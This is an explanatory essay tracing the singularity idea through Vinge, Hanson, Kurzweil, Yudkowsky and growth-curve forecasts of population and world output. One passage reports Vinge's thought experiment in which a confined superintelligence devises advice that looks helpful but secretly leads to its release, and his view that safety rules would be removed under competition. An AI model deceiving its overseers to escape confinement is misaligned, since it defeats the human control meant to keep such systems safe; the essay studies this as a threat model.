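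The levelling-off he had described in 1993 did not come on schedule. In notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) wrote that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection. This removed one reason to expect failure but was not evidence that the software would work.

### Later versions

When friends asked in 2010 whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge said he still held to his range of 2005 to 2030. He described the singularity as the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe, a phrase he had also used in 2007. He left open how likely the catastrophes were, so the phrase does not imply that the singularity was likely overall.

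Vinge's standard for superhuman intelligence also rose. In 1993 he wrote of greater than human intelligence, but by 2007 he was describing creatures, which people might create or become, that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that was better than people at mathematics and programming but not at writing novels might meet the earlier description but clearly not the later one.

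Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, discussed how sudden the change could be. The passage that Gizmodo reprinted describes what he called a hard takeoff, in which an experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this possibility partly on the rise of humans among the animals and partly on malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The worm is good evidence that a program can copy itself very quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a program can become more intelligent, because no copy of Slammer was more intelligent than the first.

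In 2010, Vinge slightly revised his list of routes to a singularity. He dropped biology, which he said "doesn't have legs" in this context, and added "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through everything people make. He thought one of the strongest arguments that a singularity would happen was the number of separate projects that might lead to it. He also came to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a better comparison than the rise of humans. In that case, many kinds of mind would appear at roughly the same time, unless the first ones blocked the rest.

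### Competition brings it about, and nobody is promised control

Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent a singularity if one was possible. He wrote in the 1993 paper that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

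This argument is persuasive about a ban in one country, but less so about the case Vinge himself raised, in which all the governments are afraid. For somebody else to get there first, at least one government or company would have to go ahead without the others stopping it. That may well happen, but Vinge asserted it without arguing for it. Chalmers, who thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, gave more weight to the possibility that people would choose not to go on.

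In Vinge's view, winning the competition to build a superintelligent machine would not give the winner control of it. He thought Good had captured the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit can use a person. Vinge considered two ways of controlling the machine and rejected both.

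One way to keep the machine safe was to confine it and examine its results before using them, as the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A minute for the captors would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise advice that seemed helpful but led to release. The other way was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, so people competing with one another would favour the dangerous ones.

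In Vinge's account, competition does harm by making people build the machine and then remove its safeguards. A rational competitor who knew that a machine nobody controls gives nobody an advantage would want to stop before the last step. But each earlier step gives an advantage, and if the event surprises even the researchers, they would not know which step was the last.

Vinge applied the point to countries in 1998. He imagined two nation states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, both convinced that whichever succeeded first would win a final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology, until the race comes down to a few hours in which both take enormous chances. He thought that this "might be a real extinction event". He did not endorse the two states' belief that the first to succeed would win.

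In the same replies, Vinge guessed that geography would matter much less. He thought something like a third world might still exist, but scattered everywhere, perhaps city block by city block. If so, countries would be a poor unit for describing who had gone through the singularity.

Vinge thought people could still influence the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, though it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

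### The 1998 argument about whether the far side is unknowable

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, Vinge said that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson thought this was doing harm because, as he wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and the argument then continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for technologies that might transform human life.

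Hanson objected that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. As Vinge quotes him, he complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people. He said that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

Vinge admitted that he had no conclusive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman might have a conscious self not much deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. He now defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also said that he enjoyed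 speculating about superhumans, and that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list, was mostly satisfied. Few thoughtful people would deny that a billion years of further progress could produce something very hard to imagine. Vinge's timing was radical, since he expected superhuman machines within decades and a transformation of that size within a few years afterwards. Hanson took the argument from evolution to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on world economic growth.

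In the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney, a regular on the list, suggested a partial answer. He thought computers had to pass a threshold before they made a difference, and they did not yet add enough to human brainpower to do so. If their power kept growing, they would supply most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might take about two years to double, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's threshold explains why faster computers had not yet accelerated the economy, but not how sharp the acceleration would be once they did, and Vinge still had only an analogy to support his claim that the change would be sudden.

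Finney also suggested that humans might predict a few coarse facts about superhuman minds without following their thoughts, just as a butterfly that understands nothing of human society often does well around people by avoiding all large animals. The strong claim of unknowability rules out even these coarse predictions, so nobody could forecast who, or which country, would benefit.

On 16 September Vinge restated his position. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be less understandable than before. He specified nothing else about the world after superhuman intelligence. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems as most likely. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

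Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle," and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans. Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come were separate from the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them. That criticism was somewhat harsh, because Vinge had given reasons for both opinions, but Hanson was right about the definition, since someone can accept both of Vinge's points and still expect the change to take a century.

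In his last selected post, Vinge considered whether "horizon" was a better word. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the change as a horizon. He kept "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same people continue past it, and he doubted that identity would survive so large a change. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child includes the embryo, but he did not think "horizon" was a good word for what had happened to the embryo.

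## Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the split into three meanings

Hanson had complained that Vinge's concept left out how soon and how fast the change would come. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that recognize speech and printed text, gave definite answers to both. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date at 2045 by extrapolating the price of computing.

### The law of accelerating returns

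In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil explains that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Moore's law is only one case of it, since computing was already getting cheaper when it ran on relays and vacuum tubes. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another takes over, so a series of S-shaped curves adds up to one long exponential. His chart of computing per dollar runs from 1939 to 2023, and he thinks the trend goes back at least to the 1880s.

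In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technology doubles about every year, which means a thousandfold increase in ten years and a billionfold increase in thirty. He also wrote that the pace of technological progress as a whole doubles every decade, so he expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. If each decade is twice as fast as the one before, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The date of 2045 comes from the price of computing, which, unlike a "year of progress", can be measured.

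### The arithmetic behind 2029 and 2045

The calculation needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. One of Kurzweil's estimates starts from the retina, whose image processing would take a computer about a billion instructions per second to match. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of tissue, so matching it should take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Other methods gave estimates of up to 10¹⁵, and he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be cautious.

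Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has by around 2020. The software would take about a decade longer. Engineers would develop it by working out how the brain works, using scanners whose resolution was doubling every year. They would have good models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

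Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by comparing the computing hardware the world makes in a year with all the human brains alive. He assumed the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each come to 10²⁶ calculations per second.

| Calculations per second | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
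| What the world buys in a year (× 10⁹) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New computing compared with all brains | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045, when he expected a billionfold expansion of human brainpower. He rejected the early 2030s because he thought merely equalling human brainpower would not be a profound enough expansion.

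AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and objects that the argument never explains the figure of a billion. The number might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened. But it is unclear why doubling the world's brainpower every year in the 2030s would not already be disruptive. The group also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with all existing human brains, though this matters little if computers last only a few years.

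The growth rate matters more. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, which at one a year would last from about 2031 to 2061. Kurzweil thought that specialized chips and idle machines on the internet might raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, but yearly doubling would still not reach 10²⁶ until about 2051. The calculation reaches 2045 because he expected the doubling time to shrink. He had already claimed "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001).

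His later figures don't show that. In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the first book came out. This is 13 or 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Honigmann, who reviewed the sequel for the *Spectator*, gave the current level as 48 billion computations per second per dollar. At that rate $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³, about 1/200 of what Kurzweil had forecast for 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 41 more doublings. They would have to come every six months to reach it before 2045, and at the recent pace they would take until about 2080.

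Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His case is stronger for AI than for hardware. In an interview with Science Friday about the new book, he kept both dates and added that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. If he is right, they will have done it with far less computing per dollar than he thought they would need. His forecast would then have succeeded, but the calculations behind it, which are the same kind that give 2045, would have been a poor guide.

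### From a rupture to a merger

In the 2001 essay Kurzweil still described the singularity much as Vinge had, as a "rupture in the fabric of human history", and counted the merger of people with machines among its implications. By 2005 he was using the word for a period. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes his definition of it as a time when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". The reviewer rightly finds this vaguer than the older meaning, the arrival of machine superintelligence. It is hard to say when such a period begins, and historians argue about the start of the Industrial Revolution for much the same reason.

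The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2005 book claims that "the merging is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge had earlier used nearly the same words to call superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Kurzweil's own statements at the time were less consistent. In questions and answers written for the book, he called the merger "just the precursor" and placed the singularity at the point where progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. His article *Reinventing humanity* combines the two ideas and describes people joining their brainpower with that of their computers during the singularity itself.

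By 2024 Kurzweil had made his meaning clear. He wrote that nanotechnology will connect people's brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity". Publishers Weekly quotes a sentence from the book in which superhuman AI helps engineers build the connection. So superhuman AI comes first, in the 2030s according to the jacket, and the singularity follows in about 2045. Vinge would have said that the singularity had already happened by then, so two people could expect the same events over the next twenty years and still date the singularity a decade apart.

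Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 but also reduced the size of the change he predicted, perhaps by a factor of several hundred. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his earlier prediction that people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by then. In the sequel, he predicts that they will have "millions of times" the computing power that biology gave them.

Kurzweil kept the comparison with black holes but weakened it. In 2005 he compared the singularity to an event horizon, but added that people can reason about what lies beyond it, as physicists do about black holes. In 2024 he called the word a metaphor, said that no rate of change would become infinite, and predicted that people would improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt. The future may therefore never become incomprehensible to anyone who merges with AI.

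### Does the hardware bring the intelligence?

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He argued that the software would arrive in time because brain scans and databases were doubling every year, with working models of the brain following close behind. AI Impacts notes that he never turned this into a number of years, so there is no way to check whether the software would keep up with the hardware. Doubling a scanner's resolution gives a finer picture of the brain, but it doesn't necessarily double neuroscientists' understanding.

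Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked this part of the argument. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he held that researchers had barely begun to understand the brain and would need a massive acceleration of science to finish by 2045. He also listed creating something equivalent to a brain from scratch as another way to get the software. Today's language models are closer to that, since their makers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text without waiting for neuroscience. The slow progress of neuroscience is therefore a weaker objection to Kurzweil than it looked, but he has also lost his original reason for expecting the software by 2045.

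The last step, from a billion times the computing to a profound expansion of intelligence, also has a gap. The extra computing might only produce more thinking of the same quality, as in Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at enormous speed. Kurzweil answers that machines add perfect memory and instant sharing of knowledge to human pattern recognition. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages over people doesn't make a machine better overall.

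### A chart that always points to today

Kurzweil argues that the law covers more than computing, partly by charting milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which he reads as steady acceleration over billions of years.

The pattern depends on which events someone chooses. Suppose a historian with no theory picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is nine tenths of the age of the event before it, so the points form a straight line, and the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have found the events converging on 1900. People do tend to choose events this way, counting the telephone and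 the computer as separate breakthroughs but several thousand years of farming as one.

Kurzweil replied by redrawing the chart with fifteen lists of milestones that other people had compiled. This shows that he didn't rig the selection, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, which is that they know more about recent centuries than about remote ones. The objection doesn't affect the date of 2045, which doesn't depend on the milestones, but it weakens the claim that the price of computing is an instance of a general law of history.

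Kurzweil also had an answer to people who doubt that anyone can forecast technology. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the laws of thermodynamics accurately predict how the whole gas behaves. He argued that the combined result of many projects is likewise predictable, even though single projects are not. The comparison works best if projects fail independently of each other, but a physical limit or a fall in demand would affect all of them at once.

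Kurzweil also cited his own record as evidence, and in 2010 he scored his predictions as 86% accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions that some independent estimates are much lower.

### Quiggin's objection from demand

The Australian economist John Quiggin took the price of computing more seriously than anything else in the book. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) complained that progress outside computing had become very slow. His copy had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, and nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin. He also reported that the chip industry's plans allowed for perhaps another hundredfold gain. Kurzweil expected new kinds of hardware to continue the gains after that, and this prediction has held up well. Over 18 years, computing per dollar would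 have risen about 500-fold at Quiggin's rate of one doubling every two years, and about 260,000-fold at Kurzweil's rate. It actually rose 11,200-fold, which is almost exactly halfway between those two figures when counted in doublings.

Quiggin mainly asked how cheaper computing affects the rest of the economy. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and computing takes up more of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand. Spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is greater than one.

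If the elasticity is above one, computing spreads through industry after industry, and each starts to improve as fast as computers do. This had happened in communications, where Quiggin estimated technical progress at 4 or 5% a year for decades and then 70% a year from about 1990. He thought a few years of such progress across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it wasn't exactly Kurzweil's singularity. If the elasticity is below one, computers become almost free and stop contributing to growth, while the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Ordinary growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one. In 2005 Quiggin judged it to be a little above one. He remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out the fast case.

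In October 2026, Quiggin (2026) republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The review doesn't support the subtitle, because it contains no estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive. Its best argument is about what people will buy. A month later, Quiggin (2026) put that argument to better use in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applying it to spending on data centres. He argued that either superintelligent agents will take over the economy, or AI will transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and most of the money will be lost. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but said that no one could tell for sure.

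He disputes that Kurzweil's curve would lead to the transformation, but not the curve itself. Computing could keep getting cheaper on schedule until 2045 without changing most people's lives very much.

### Three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted, or Kurzweil's curve of accelerating change, often in the same conversation. Yudkowsky (2007) separated these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

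| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds greater than human will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it |
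| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, so minds race far past human level |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Under the strong horizon claim, that person is trying to outguess a greater mind. Under the strong explosion claim, the prediction is too slow, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would improve computers faster than Moore's law predicts.

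Kurzweil is open to this criticism. He expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and then redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, yet he predicts the state of computing in 2045 by extending the curve that human engineers produced. He could answer that the curve already includes this feedback, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. But then he has to assume that replacing the engineers with machines would not change the slope any further.

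Kurzweil's 2024 claim that people will merge with AI doesn't fit any of the three schools. It concerns who will undergo the change, and it needs its own evidence, mostly from neuroscience and medicine. Cheaper computing might help with brain implants, but falling prices aren't evidence that the implants work.

Evidence for one school may also not support the others. Computing per dollar has doubled about every 16 months for 18 years, which is good evidence for the core claim of accelerating change. An intelligence explosion would require AI to be making the improvements, and the doubling times would normally have to get shorter. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one, in which AI improves software, chip technology or the production of chips. A steady fall in prices that human engineers brought about isn't evidence for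 any of these loops. Conversely, if the software loop is strong enough, an explosion could happen in a year when chips don't improve.

A machine can also be past the horizon, in the sense that the people who face it can't predict what it will do, without starting an intelligence explosion. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is an example. A player who could have predicted its every move would have been as good as Deep Blue. Almost no one could have done that, though many people could have predicted that it would beat them. Yet Deep Blue never designed a better chess computer.

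People are now looking for direct evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 summary of the debate in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress was due to AI itself. The estimate depends on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating and that AI research gets harder as it goes on. METR and Naam disagree about the returns that Chalmers and Yudkowsky identified as the central issue, and both could accept Kurzweil's chart of computing prices without changing their positions.

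## Dates computed from growth curves

Kurzweil dated the singularity from the price of computing. Other forecasters have used the growth of population or economic output. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population and found that it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

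### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster and his two coauthors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began with the way biologists usually model a population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so crowding slows population growth until their number levels off. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three suggested that a large human population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. In their account, more people means better technology and living conditions, which raise the growth rate further and produce hyperbolic growth.

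They fitted this law to 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, which is the middle of November 2026. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The formula missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average.

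The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For more than thirty years, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), published as the doomsday date arrived, says the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and dates its divergence from the actual population to about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The actual population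 fell below the predicted one at about that time, so both sources can be right to within a year or so.

The growth rate departed from the formula well before the total population did. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The formula required growth of 2.1% by about 1980 and a higher rate every year after that. The total stayed close to the curve for another decade or so because it had been above the curve and because slower growth takes time to affect the total. The formula would therefore still have seemed accurate in 1990 to anyone who checked only the total.

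### Why it failed

The formula depends on population growing faster as living conditions improve. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article published two weeks before the date, explains why that stopped. Population had been growing because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. As fewer children died, parents had fewer children, especially once contraception and city life spread. Origo reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

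Von Foerster and colleagues proposed avoiding this outcome by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. IBTimes UK reports that it is now slightly less than half. They thought the cut would require a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", with measures such as heavy taxes on large families. Some governments did restrict births, but most of the world never had such a mechanism.

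The authors probably did not mean the prediction literally. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so choosing a Friday the 13th was a joke, and they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". They also wrote that on doomsday the clever population "annihilates itself". Two weeks later, Science News based a headline on that phrase, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), an Argentine article from August, more sensibly treats the date as the limit of the formula rather than a countdown.

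The paper's case for its own accuracy rests partly on a mistake that later forecasts also invite. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the formula had to be extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation, and the margin had shrunk to about ten years. But these margins measure how well the data fix the date *if* the law continues to hold, not the chance that it will stop holding. The extrapolation of only 4% in time also had to cover all the growth from 2.8 billion people to infinity.

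### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had pressed Vinge on how fast the change would come, tried a different shape of curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modelled history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. His 54 data points for world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, went back to two million BC.

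In his preferred version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the underlying doubling time under industry is 6.3 years. When he was writing, the economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. He attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way, and said the industrial mode would not outweigh the older one until 2020.

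Hanson's model fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004, four years after the paper. Some of Hanson's advantage comes from having more constants to adjust, but the hyperbola was also plainly implausible, because the economy was growing at only a few per cent a year.

He then asked what another transition like the previous ones would do. Farming had sped growth up about 250 times, and industry about 145 times. Dividing the existing doubling time of 6.3 years by those figures gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

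The timing was much less clear. If the industrial mode lasted until the economy had grown by as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth differently gives 2067 or 2075. Treating the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the counting method.

Hanson also tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A simpler version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it had the industrial mode arriving in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

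Even the growth rates are weak statistical evidence, because there are only two transitions, or three if brains count. Hanson seems to have become more careful about this during 2000. In the May version he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, if one accepted the model. According to the abstract of the December version, the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear in that time.

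Hanson returned to the idea in 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He used "singularity" to mean an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and thought that machines with human-level intelligence could cause one. He had in mind a sudden speed-up of the world economy, not infinite growth or a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. The essay opens with Hanson expecting such a change, but on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said this was put "a bit too boldly" and that his last draft had only said it might happen.

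Econlib (2008) quotes a passage from the essay that gives a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times, after which an economy that doubles in about 15 years would double in "a week to a month". Those figures are not quite consistent, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Starting from the 2000 paper's underlying doubling time of about six years gives roughly the quoted range.

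In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had used a different method and reached a quite different date. He argued that growth is slow as long as it depends on how much people are willing to save, but could become fast if investments paid so well that only the world's total wealth limited them. From historical trends, he estimated that this switch was about a century and a half away.

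### Other fits, and Roodman's random histories

The physicists Johansen and Sornette defended the hyperbola in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000). They found that population and economic output were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, such as water turning to ice, rather than a real infinity. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University reviewed this family of models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, so the result depends heavily on a quantity that is very hard to measure.

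Roodman made the most careful attempt to compute a date for the singularity, in work for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. His data on world output, in 1990 dollars, run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

The effects of a plague or an invention carry forward, so a good century makes the next one richer too. Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve and treated each point's distance from it as error, which left out this effect. Roodman built a model using mathematics that economists developed for pricing financial options, in which a random shock at each moment alters everything that follows. He fitted the model to the data and used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories.

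The simulated histories varied enormously. In a sample of twenty that began in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. The actual record fit the model well, staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an infinity merely possible, but in runs starting from 2019 it was almost certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

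That range allows for random events and uncertainty about the model's constants, but not for the model having the wrong shape, and Roodman found signs that the shape is wrong. He refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a certain year, and compared the next observation with the prediction. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted range each time, while all four observations since 1990 were lower than predicted.

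The recent shortfall is large enough to move the date by decades. On Roodman's fitted line, output is $500 trillion ten years before the explosion and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. A line through those two points has an annual growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years remaining, which gives more than 6% for 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Keeping the shape of the curve but starting from that rate moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2067, and starting from 2.5% moves it to about 2090. This correction is rough, but there is some support for the lower rate. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) found that world growth was settling towards a constant rate of about 2.5%, which would make it exponential and remove the singularity.

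Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite in 2047, because inventions take time to spread. This delay rules out an infinity much as Ord's minimum generation time does, though the economy could still become enormous. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He took this to mean that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could head toward either explosive growth or collapse. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), a new version of his technical paper, keeps the median of 2047 but contrasts it with a more conventional forecast, in which growth falls to 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

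### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015 and published it in 2021. In it, he worked out what economic statistics should look like if computing were about to cause runaway growth, then checked whether the actual statistics matched.

A singularity could come through demand, if spending on computing rises as its price falls, as in Quiggin's fast case. It could also come through supply, if machines can easily replace workers. In that case, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity should rise faster and faster. Nordhaus found that a few indicators, including capital's share of income, were changing as expected before a singularity, but most were not. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

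Nordhaus's tests have an advantage over the growth curves because they can fail while there is still time to notice. The 1960 formula appeared to hold until halfway to its doomsday date. But his data predate the current AI boom, so a sign that was absent then could appear later.

### Why the dates differ

| Work | What it measures | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | Infinity | 2026, ± 5.5 years |
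| Hanson, rejected hyperbola | Output | Infinity | 2004 |
| Hanson, preferred model | Output | A much faster growth mode | Sample dates from 1976 to 2120 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | Change of regime | 2052, ± 10 years |
| Roodman | Output | Infinity, in the model | Median 2047, ± 16 years |

The choice between population and output matters most for recent history. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians estimate it by multiplying an estimate of population by an income close to subsistence. For most of the past, the two curves therefore have nearly the same shape. After about 1800 output grew faster than population, as people grew richer and later had fewer children. Population growth has since slowed, and a curve fitted to population has clearly failed. Output growth has slowed less, so a curve fitted to output can still put the singularity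 in the future.

Ancient data are also very uncertain, and they affect the result a great deal. Hanson replaced the usual population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which he considered forty-year-old speculation, with newer ones based partly on genetics. Roodman didn't go back that far, because he thought the numbers too conjectural and doubted that human society worked the same way before language. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows how much the choice of period can matter. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies an infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century. If a single law governed all of history, these dates should agree much more closely.

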